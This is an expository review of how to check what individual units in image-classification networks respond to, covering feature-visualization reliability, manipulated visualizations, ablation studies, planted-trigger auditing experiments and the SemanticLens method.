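The most useful first step in checking a single unit is to look at a random sample of all the photographs that activate it, rather than the nine that activate it most strongly. If one in five of these photographs shows a second concept, a random sample of nine would miss it 13% of the time (0.8⁹), and the top nine could miss it every time if the concept causes only medium activations. A random sample needs 59 photographs to have a 95% chance of including a concept that appears in 5% of the photographs that activate the unit. It is best to draw separate samples at medium and strong activations, in case the unit behaves differently at each.

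If the photographs seem to fall into groups, the contributions from the layer below can help decide whether the groups are real. This check uses only the first half of DUNE's procedure and doesn't change the model. If cats and cars activate the unit through different lower units, the two responses probably have separate causes. But the same would be true of dogs facing left and dogs facing right, so a person still has to judge whether the groups are related.

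Testing the most plausible shared property makes that judgment easier to defend. If unit 55 responded to pairs of shiny round spots, two buttons on a coat should activate it, and a cat with closed eyes should activate it much less. If no shared property passes the test, an accurate description is a list with proportions, such as "cat faces in about 60% of active photographs, car fronts in about 30%, other things in the rest". A direction that separates the cats from the cars may be easier to name, but it needs the same checks before it replaces the unit in an explanation.

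## When the optimized image misrepresents the unit

People use an optimized image to predict how a unit responds to photographs, but the search that produces the image mostly passes through pictures that a camera would not produce. If the network processes those pictures differently from photographs, the predictions can be wrong even if the optimized image looks clear.

### Same behaviour, different images

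In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualizations without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data (here, photographs). The image then depends on something irrelevant to the unit's normal behavior. Their formula for this definition covers the reverse case, in which two units behave differently but have the same visualization, so the image leaves out something relevant.

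They showed both cases by altering trained networks. In GoogLeNet's last layer, each unit gives the score for one category, so it is clear what the optimized image should show. After the alteration, each unit in the layer had the optimized image of the unit 100 places further along. They could also make the search produce a picture of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The altered network made the same prediction as the original 99.5% of the time on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same categories, and 98.6% of the time on NINCO, a collection of photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories.

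In the second demonstration, all 512 units in a hidden layer of a ResNet-50 ended up with nearly identical optimized images, although each unit still had a different pattern of responses to photographs. Accuracy did not change, and neither did any prediction on ImageNet-V2 or NINCO.

Both alterations rely on the differences between optimized images and photographs. Training shapes a network's behaviour on photographs but leaves its behaviour on other inputs largely unconstrained. The usual search starts from noise and ends at a picture that is easy to tell from a photograph, so it stays among these other inputs throughout. The network's behaviour on them need not match its behaviour on photographs, and someone can change one without changing the other. Borowski and colleagues found that stopping the search early does not bring the images closer to photographs.

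Geirhos and colleagues also altered a network trained to resist adversarial examples, a type that might seem safer because people learn more from its optimized images. The network's accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

This matters most to people examining a model they did not train. Nguyen and colleagues proposed in a 2019 survey making feature visualization part of testing AI applications. If this were adopted, a company that wanted to hide a bias from a regulator would have a reason to alter the images. Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether this will ever be a realistic threat, and they meant their demonstrations mainly as a proof of concept. They also concede that a known trick is easy to detect, though a developer could respond with a new one. They still conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable auditing tool for anyone who did not train the model.

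### Top photographs as a safeguard

One precaution is to compare the optimized image with the photographs that activate the unit most. If the image shows a penguin and the photographs all show rifles, something is wrong. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues found in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) that someone can change the optimized image without adding any parts to the network, but the top photographs stay largely the same.

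However, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, showed that someone can change the top photographs too, and Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed the photographs and the optimized image together. Agreement between the two is therefore reassuring only if there is no reason to suspect the model's supplier.

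The photographs that activate a unit most are still harder to falsify than an optimized image, because they are ranked by the unit's actual responses. Changing which photographs rank highest requires changing the unit's response to at least some photographs, but possibly only a few. A random sample from the whole activation range therefore gives better protection than the top nine.

In an unaltered network, a mismatch usually comes from a problem such as a failed search or a strong prior. The photographs can also be the less reliable part of the comparison. Zhou and colleagues, who developed EnergyDPS, argue that a cut-off on activation tends to collect photographs that only just exceed it, so a slightly different cut-off can select a noticeably different set. The effect was modest in their simulation with two-dimensional data, where a small rise in the required average activation moved 3.5%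 of the probability to other inputs with a cut-off, compared with 1.9% with their method.

### Following the image through the layers

Few networks have been altered by an adversary, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether an unaltered GoogLeNet processes optimized images the same way it processes photographs.

An optimized image can strongly excite the output unit "cat" without showing how the network recognizes cats in photographs. If the image does explain this, it should excite the unit through the same lower-layer features that cat photographs activate, such as paws and fur. Output units are well suited to this comparison between optimized images and photographs because their meaning is known and plenty of photographs should excite them.

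The test compares two images by the activations they produce in a given layer. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations, from strongest to weakest. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, a layer with four units might respond like this:

| Image | Paw unit | Fur unit | Grass unit | Wheel unit |
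|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph A | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat photograph B | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Optimized image for "cat" | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |

The two photographs differ only in the order of grass and wheel, and their correlation is 0.8. The correlation between photograph A and the optimized image is 0, even though both activate the fur unit.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because two photographs of cats are never processed identically and two unrelated photographs still have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore computed three averages for each layer:

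- *s* (same), between photographs of the same category
- *d* (different), between photographs of different categories
- *v* (visualization), between photographs of a category and optimized images for it

They then rescaled the third:

normalized similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

A value of 1 means the network processes the optimized image as much like a cat photograph as it does another cat photograph. A value of 0 means the network processes the image no more like a cat photograph than it does a photograph of a pizza. If s is 0.30, d is 0.20 and v is 0.21, the normalized similarity is 0.1.

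A complete comparison over ImageNet's 1,000 categories and the network's 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years. The researchers instead drew ten categories at random, made ten optimized images for each with the 2017 recipe, and compared only a fraction of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified and the few layers where s and d were nearly equal.

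The normalized similarity stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since an image can show a cat without having the fine texture of a photograph. But the low values continue into layers that *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects, where an image of a cat should resemble other images of cats. The rise near the end offers limited reassurance because the search directly increases the score of an output unit, which should produce some agreement close to the output however the earlier layers process the image.

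### What a low score means

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network processes optimized images differently just because they are unusual. They recomputed the two reference values, s and d, with photographs from ImageNet-V2 and then from NINCO. The value of s did not drop sharply, which it should have done if unusual images generally produced low similarities. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed photographs of the same category from these collections much more similarly than it processed optimized images and ImageNet photographs.

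This rules out the idea that any departure from the training data would have the same effect, but it compares unusual photographs with each other, while the main test compares images from two different sources. A closer control would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats. If drawings also scored near 0, the low score of optimized images would be weaker evidence about feature visualization and stronger evidence that the network's middle layers are narrowly tuned to photographs.

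The measure also treats every position in an activation map as a separate value, giving 802,816 values in GoogLeNet's largest layer. A photograph with a cat on the left will therefore match one with a cat on the right poorly in the early layers. The normalization partly corrects for this, because photographs of the same category have the same problem, but an optimized image that repeats its pattern across the whole frame may still lose similarity just because of its layout. Averaging each channel's map before comparing would show whether the image activates the wrong channels or the right channels in unusual places.

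Backgrounds also affect the score. Photographs of cows tend to include grass, which makes them more alike in the layers that respond to grass. An optimized image of a cow without grass would score lower, even though feature visualization is meant to leave out what merely accompanies the cow. This could explain a moderately low score, but could hardly explain one near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects.

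An optimized image can also pass the test and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs in which all cows stand on grass. A realistic optimized image for this unit could show a cow on grass, and someone could wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. They therefore regard the test as necessary but not sufficient, so a method that passes it still needs further checks.

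The photographs that most strongly activate a unit automatically pass a test of similarity to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this may be why people learn more from them than from optimized images. The explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, people should learn most from the optimized images that are most similar to photographs, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

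### The test on newer methods

The original test covered one network, one method of optimizing images and the units of one layer, so other methods might do better. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the test in a slightly different form, averaging the correlations over all layers, and conventional optimized images again did badly.

The paper's own method did much better. It starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and maximizes

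a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the unit's activation, h(x) stands for the activations in one of the network's layers, and λ sets how strongly the search must keep these close to their values for the original photograph. Applied to a photograph of an iguana and the unit for some other category, it exaggerates whatever in the photograph already speaks for that category. The resulting images correlated more strongly with photographs of the target category than those photographs did with each other.

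Much of this success comes from the design. The search starts from a photograph, and the penalty increases as hidden activations move away from those of a photograph. Without the penalty, the network processed the images more like conventional optimized images. With a very strong penalty, similarity to photographs was excellent in early layers but fell in later ones, and an intermediate setting worked best. The results do show that an image can excite a unit more than the original photograph does while the network processes it normally. But the score is not independent evidence that the image explains the unit, because the method optimizes for something close to what the score measures.

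The paper also describes how such an image can mislead. When the researchers chose categories that the iguana photograph suppressed, such as "school bus", the search still changed the photograph substantially, so a viewer could conclude that the network had seen something bus-like in the iguana. They recommend using a separate method to estimate how much each part of the original photograph contributed to the unit's activation, then hiding the parts of the image that contributed little.

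An experiment with people gave only weak support for accentuated images. Participants saw an explanation of why one photograph activated a unit, then chose which of two similar photographs also activated it. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with top photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuated images (p = 0.021), but its standard errors are about 5 points, twice the gap between the two kinds of explanation. Even if the network processes an image along a normal route, that may do little to help people predict which photographs activate a unit.

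Görgün and colleagues report a related result for VITAL, though they did not run the layer test on it. They plotted ResNet50's activations just before the output, for five breeds of dog, as points on a two-dimensional map. Photographs formed five separate clusters. The images from the 2017 recipe all fell in one spot, away from every photograph, while VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right clusters. VITAL copies the activation statistics of photographs, so one would expect this result, and here too the test partly measures what the method optimizes. Such maps can also distort distances.

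An image can produce the right activations and still be hard to recognize. Images from DeepInversion, a third method in the comparison, also fell in the right clusters, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognize a dog in them.

EnergyDPS should do well on the layer test because it keeps its samples close to natural images. This is still worth testing, since a picture can look natural to a person and contain fine patterns that no photograph has. For a fair comparison, the scoring should use layers that the method did not try to match.

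The test can also apply to a hidden unit. Photographs that strongly activate the unit can take the place of the category, and random photographs can provide the lower reference value. The comparison then covers only the layers below the unit.

### What the highest point reveals about the rest

Better methods might bring optimized images closer to photographs, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies even to a perfect search. An optimized image is, at best, the input that maximizes the unit's activation, f(x). Their argument concerns how much that maximum reveals about f(x) for other inputs.

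The assumptions are generous. The person knows exactly which inputs activate the unit most and least, and knows both activations. From these, the person may use any rule to predict f(x), the unit's activation on a new input x. Inputs are images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and activations are scaled to the same range.

For an example with a single input, let x be the visible share of a lamp, from 0 for no lamp to 1 for a whole one. Two units respond as follows, with straight lines between x = 0, 0.5 and 1:

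| Visible share of the lamp, x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit F | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Activation of unit G | 0 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

The activations of units F and G both keep rising as more of a lamp becomes visible, from a minimum of 0 with no lamp to a maximum of 1 with a whole one. The two units therefore have the same visualizations. But F barely responds to a half-hidden lamp, while G responds to it nearly as strongly as to a whole one.

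Any rule for reading the visualizations has to make the same prediction for both units, because it receives the same information about them. At x = 0.5 the true values are 0.96 apart, so the rule will be wrong by at least 0.48 for one of the two. Always predicting the halfway value, 0.5, is never wrong by more than 0.5. The proof uses a pair of functions whose values at the midpoint are exactly 0 and 1, which raises this minimum error to 0.5. So in the worst case, the best possible reading of the images is no more accurate than always guessing the middle, and it can't tell whether the activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

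These functions are not exotic. If r(x) is a small network unit that outputs x − 0.5 and replaces negative values with 0, then

F(x) = 0.04x + 1.92r(x)

G(x) = 1.96x − 1.92r(x)

so a network needs only one such unit to compute either of them.

Knowing more about the function could help, and Geirhos and colleagues work through a series of assumptions:

| Assumption about the function | Can one predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can one tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
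|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize its average error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
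| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that for any rule and almost any function of the given type, another function of the same type has the same visualizations, but the rule predicts it badly. The exceptions are mostly trivial, such as constant functions, though weighted sums have more of them.

A limit on the slope helps because it prevents sudden changes. A function that rises from 0 to 1 while x goes from 0 to 1 must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere. If the limit is 1, the function can only be the straight line f(x) = x, so the two end points determine the whole function. With a limit of 2, both F and G are possible, since their steepest slope is 1.96.

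A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. With the same end points as before, its value at x = 0.5 must lie between 0 and 0.5, so a prediction of 0.25 is wrong by at most 0.25. The range widens as x increases, and at x = 0.9 the value can be anything from just above 0 to 0.9.

It may seem surprising that a weighted sum fails, given that the optimized input for 3x₁ + 4x₂ had the same proportions as the weights. In that example the input vector had a limited length. Here each pixel has its own limits, so the search pushes every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0, and the result shows only the signs. For example, these two units

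0.1 + 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂

0.9 + 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂

both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1). At (1, 1), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues note that a suitable penalty in the search could make weighted sums predictable again. A prior, which can hide a unit's real preferences, can in this case reveal them.

The result also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly near them. Computing several diverse images has the same limitation. Measuring the unit's activation on photographs from across its whole activation range avoids this problem, because it measures f(x) directly instead of inferring it from the peaks.

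### Do the worst cases occur in practice?

The theorem shows that the images cannot guarantee a correct reading, because for every unit a person reads correctly, there could be another with the same images that the same reading gets wrong. It does not show that trained networks contain many such pairs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their examples are simple functions that training could easily produce. This answers the objection that the examples are contrived, but it does not show that networks tend to learn such functions. Estimating how often networks learn them would require a much better theory of what training produces, and Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

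The proof also measures a rule by its largest error over all possible inputs, most of which look like noise. Someone interested only in photographs could accept large errors on noise. But the errors need not be confined to a few odd inputs, since F and G differ by 0.48 on average over the whole range of x.

A more direct objection is that people in forced-choice tests did predict better than chance from optimized images. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, since the way people read an image may happen to suit the units tested. They add that a person can't know in advance whether it will suit a particular unit.

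This is right for a single unit and a single image, but experiments can estimate how often people's interpretations of the images fit a given network's units. A high rate would justify some trust in the images even without a guarantee. However, most of the good scores come from extreme queries, where knowing the highest and lowest points helps most. In the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, scores fell almost to chance with less extreme queries, a kind of failure that the theorem allows but does not require.

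The theory also suggests that units whose activation changes in a simpler way should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which they had people's scores. They started the search from photographs that strongly activate a unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units with less turning at the start of the search were easier for people to understand, with a correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001), but the relationship weakened when later steps were included. A second measure, the search path's distance from a straight line, had no relationship with people's scores (0.02, p = 0.86). Because only one of several measures succeeded, the evidence is weak, and the researchers call it preliminary. If the result holds up, developers could train networks to have simpler units. The researchers propose this as one remedy, and the other is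 to explain units by something other than their maximum.

### Exploring with images, confirming with photographs

Despite the title of their paper, Geirhos and colleagues still see uses for optimized images. On their conference poster, they recommend the images for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but advise against using them for confirmation. In the paper, they also recommend always combining the images with other methods, such as photographs from a dataset, and running the layer test on every new visualization method.

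If the optimized image for a "wolf" unit contains white patches that could be snow, a researcher can test whether the unit responds to snow by measuring its activation on photographs of wolves on grass and huskies on snow. The image is useful here even if the network processes it strangely, because the conclusion rests on the photographs. If the image contains no white, the same test is still worth running, because the optimization may have found a peak unrelated to snow while snow raises the unit's activation in thousands of ordinary photographs.

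## From a unit to the model's decisions

A correct label doesn't show that the network uses the unit for the labelled concept. The next layer may give a bed unit tiny weights, or the unit may raise the "bedroom" score along one route and lower it by the same amount along another. Such a unit would pass every check on its responses, yet the network would classify photographs just as well without it. The network may also use a bed unit for something other than beds, such as the folded cloth on them.

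### Removing a unit and counting the damage

Ablating a unit directly tests whether the model uses it. In a classifier, the test compares accuracy on each category before and after ablation, without retraining.

A drop in accuracy after removing units means little without a comparison, since removing almost any units may do some damage. One comparison is to remove random units from the same layer. Another is to remove the units that seem to matter least for a category and check whether the network can still recognize it.

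The value that replaces a unit's activation matters too. For a unit that turns negative values into zero, an activation of zero means that the pattern is absent. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing units at their average activation harmed the network's performance more than setting them to zero, perhaps because later layers then receive a faint signal that the pattern is present everywhere.

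Overall accuracy can hide a large loss. Suppose that a classifier has 100 categories with 50 test photographs each, and gets 3,000 of the 5,000 right, or 60%. Removing the bed unit reduces the number of correctly classified bedrooms from 40 to 5. Meanwhile, the network gets 20 other photographs right that it used to mistake for bedrooms, such as nurseries and hospital wards. The new total is

3,000 − 35 + 20 = 2,985

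so overall accuracy is 59.7%. It has fallen by 0.3 percentage points, while accuracy on bedrooms has fallen from 80% to 10%. Even if the network had lost every bedroom and gained nothing elsewhere, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.8 points.

### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one category matter more than others. They studied a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small photographs, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each unit they computed

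selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activation on the category that excites it most and r is its average over all the other categories. A unit that responds to a single category scores 1, and one that responds equally to all of them scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In the digit network, selectivity was almost uncorrelated with the damage (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, though this came mostly from the early layers. Selective units were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding the best inputs for single units, may be misleading.

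Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked at accuracy on single categories instead. In an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" category by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

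The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a selective unit reduces overall accuracy no more than removing another unit does, and if anything somewhat less. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to reduce accuracy on the category it affected most.

However, the largest drop in accuracy among 365 categories will be large partly by chance. Each category had only 200 test photographs, so even random changes in the network's answers would lower accuracy a fair amount in some category. The comparison with random directions is therefore important. When Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer and removed random directions instead of units, the most affected categories lost less accuracy. They also found that removing the five units that mattered most to a category lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered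 it by more than 40, while removing random groups of units had almost no effect.

They also tested whether a unit's match with labelled concepts reveals what the network uses it for. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the network to predict, from a unit's IoU with each concept, which category would lose the most accuracy if that unit were removed. On units from two other copies, it was right 38.7% of the time. With 365 categories to choose from, that is good evidence that concept scores contain some information about a unit's role, but inferring the role this way would still be wrong for about three units in five.

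In 2020, Bau and colleagues extended the ski resort experiment by removing the units that mattered least. They ranked the units on training photographs and measured the effect of removing them on other photographs, so that a unit could not look important because of chance results on a few test images. The first column of results shows accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing scores 50%.

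| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other categories gave similar results. Removing a category's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Each category therefore depends mainly on its top 20 units, which is still more than figures usually show. For ski resorts, removing the four units for snow, mountains, houses and trees eliminates 17.4 of the 31.4 points by which the network beats guessing, so the remaining 14 points must come from something else.

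Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many categories tended to match their concepts better than units important to one category or none. This is a problem when looking for faults, because a fault that affects a single category may involve the units with the least reliable labels.

### Networks trained to avoid selective units

Even with better comparisons, ablating a unit can't show whether the network needed to learn a unit like it, because the network learned its weights with that unit in place. If several units do the same job, removing any one of them may have little effect, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the job doesn't matter.

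Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. Training normally minimizes the classification error, and they minimized

classification error − α × average selectivity

Penalizing selective units during training reduced average selectivity in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 points. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. A further check suggested that the networks had not just moved the selectivity from units to other directions.

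Selective units may still help a network learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing them does more damage in the first passes through the data than later.

These results show that a network can classify well without selective units. An ordinary network that has such units may still use them, and the 15 points lost on bedrooms are evidence that it does.

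Selectivity for a category also differs from selectivity for a concept, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a perfect sky detector has an average activation of 4 on five of ten categories and 0 on the rest. Then m is 4, r is 16 / 9 ≈ 1.8, and the detector's selectivity is only 0.38. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a network doesn't need one unit per category, but much weaker evidence about units for concepts such as sky, lamps or wheels.

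### Removing trees and adding doors

In a network that produces images, a unit's contribution is visible. Bau and colleagues studied generators that had learned from photographs, without labels, to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. They dissected the generators much as they had the classifier, but compared each unit's activation map with the objects in the generated picture.

Removing the 20 units that best matched trees from a model that generates church scenes reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The other objects stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Forcing 20 door units to a high activation at chosen positions on a building usually produced a door whose size and style suited the wall. Doing the same in the sky or on a tree produced almost nothing.

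This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the label predicts a particular visible change. But nearly half the tree area survived, so other units must also produce trees. Similarly, in a model that generates kitchen images, a threshold on one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, but some images had large windows even though the unit was inactive.

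*GAN Dissection* (2018) describes similar experiments on conference rooms. Removing 20 of 512 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the units chosen, but tables and chairs only shrank. The proposed explanation is that chairs are nearly essential to a conference room, so the generator has little freedom to omit them. In the same study, removing 20 units associated with visible flaws improved FID, a measure of image quality, from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17.

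### Claims that an experiment could refute

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos mainly object that researchers too often stop at an appealing picture. A picture of what excites a unit encourages researchers to assume that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. Leavitt and Morcos think researchers rarely test these assumptions.

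A vague claim about selective neurons can be improved in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function" can't be refuted, because nobody has said what would count against it. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" can be refuted, but finding some proves little, since they might exist without being useful. "Removing selective neurons should lower accuracy" is better because it is a causal claim. The strongest version predicts where the damage will occur and how large it will be. For example, removing a curve unit should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity for curves. The strongest version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of units. If it does, removing the best combination for curves should do more damage than removing single units.

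The bed unit only partly meets this standard. If the label is right, removing the unit should lower accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels, and it did. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare bedrooms where the bed is visible with bedrooms where it isn't, nor did they compare the unit with the best direction for beds.

Requiring proportional damage may be too strict when several units do the same job, so a failed prediction needs a follow-up before anyone discards the label.

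*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to debugging. To claim they have found the internal cause of a fault, researchers must have a component whose role stays stable, interventions with predictable effects, and a criterion for success set in advance. The paper argues that current causal methods still often fall short of this standard.

### Planting faults for people to find

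Ablation shows whether a unit matters, but an auditor wants to know whether looking at units reveals unknown faults. This is hard to test because nobody has a list of a network's real faults. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) got around this problem by planting faults themselves.

One experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet in which a small share of the images and labels had been altered, so that 12 triggers each led to a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jelly beans. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada". The patches worked on 92% to 98% of test images, but the ordinary objects worked on only 31% to 43%. Accuracy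 on normal photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Nine methods then produced images meant to reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people saw its ten best images for each trigger and chose the trigger from eight options. People scored 49% with the best method, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. After the standard correction for guessing, this means they knew the answer about 42% of the time. No method helped people identify the triggers that were styles.

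Four of the nine methods were forms of feature visualization. Images built from waves, as in the 2017 recipe, gave no convincing evidence of success. Images in which a small network computes the colour at each position did much better and were among the best, but only when they showed the output unit for the wrong answer. Images of units inside the vision model helped less.

Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that images of inner units also show much that is unrelated to the trigger. Their choice of units may also help explain the result. They took the ten units that most raised the score for the wrong answer, on average, over ordinary validation photographs. Few or none of these photographs contained the trigger, so the procedure would favour units that respond to real bullfrogs over units that respond to smiley faces.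 This weakens the result as evidence against inner units in general, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would face the same problem.

The test was easier than a real audit in some respects. Participants saw images made for a category that the experimenters knew to be faulty, and the right answer was always among the options. Networks also tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly. Because every question concerned a real fault, the experiment could not measure how often the images would lead people to see faults in a network that had none.

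### A competition to find secret triggers

The same network contained four more triggers that had been kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The researchers invited others to look for them by any means, and *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

| Method | What it produces | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
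| SNAFUE | Patches of real photographs that fool the network | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimized images for the output unit | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | An estimate of the trigger, described in words and redrawn by an image generator | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Words for the concepts that most affect the category's score | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from an image generator trained to fool the network | 4 of 4 |

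RFLA-Gen2 also got the best result yet on the original 12 faults, but the styles were still hard to find. These were guesses without a list of options, so finding three or four triggers is impressive.

Both methods that found all four planted faults could compare the faulty network with one that had none. TextCAVs, for example, can list the concepts that affect a category's score in the faulty network but not in the fault-free one. This removes the many concepts that legitimately belong to the category. An auditor of a new model may have no fault-free version to compare it with.

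Prototype Generation is the closest of the five to the methods for checking single units. When its developers maximized the output unit's score, the category's strong natural features tended to crowd out the trigger. They had to change the objective, which only partly solved the problem. An image of what excites a unit most is therefore a poor place to look for a rare fault, since other features may excite the unit more.

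In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether visualizations change at all when a network has a fault. They compared 24 altered ResNet-50s with 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in their random starting points. One of the five visualization methods they tested, caricatures, computes an image that excites a whole layer in the same way as a given photograph. They counted a method as detecting an altered network if that network's images differed from those of the normal networks by more than any normal network's images did.

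Caricatures detected all six networks with planted triggers, but only one of the four trained on photographs with the category's number printed in a corner. None of the five methods detected any of the three networks trained without a certain category, even though these networks misclassified every photograph of that category. Detection relied on an automatic measure of visual similarity, so a person might notice something it missed. Still, a fault that hardly changes the images will be hard for anyone to see in them.

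### Searching a model for suspicious cues

Real faults often come from the training photographs. If many pictures of oxen were taken on farms in one country, a network may learn the farmers, carts and palm trees along with the animal. Earlier researchers had found units for watermarks more or less by chance. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for such units deliberately.

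For each unit, SemanticLens takes the photographs that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part. CLIP converts each crop into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the average of these lists represents the unit. CLIP can convert text into the same kind of list, so a user can type "watermark" and find the units whose lists are most similar. A separate method estimates how much each unit contributed to a prediction by dividing the output score among the units, layer by layer.

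In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found that units for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people contributed to the category "ox". They then tested whether these cues affect the network's "ox" score, using generated pictures that contained the cues but no ox. With a single cue, the score almost always stayed below its level for real oxen. But when the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring categories in over half of them. The test confirms that the cues affect the score, which examining the units alone could not do, although a place in the top five doesn't mean that the network classified the picture as an ox.

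An audit of 26 other categories found units for background or accidental cues in every one. The cues included snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". The audit shows how common such cues are, but not how often they cause mistakes. Snow, for example, is a reasonable clue to a shovel as long as the network can also recognize one in a garden.

Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. They found units for plasters, rulers and reddened skin, which the network used as cues. Removing 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output slightly improved accuracy on normal images, but the network still depended on the cues. When they added a red tint to images without melanoma, accuracy on those images fell by more than 20 points. Retraining the network on images with plasters, rulers and tints added at random reduced the dependence much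 more than removing the units had.

The units therefore helped the researchers find the cues, but removing those units was a poor way to remove the cues. Presumably other units, which nobody had labelled as suspicious, also carried the information. If the researchers had removed the 40 units and then checked only normal images, they might have thought they had solved the problem.

SemanticLens also has the weaknesses of the methods it builds on. It describes a unit by its strongest responses, so it can miss a cue that activates the unit only moderately. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the average embedding of its top images may resemble neither.

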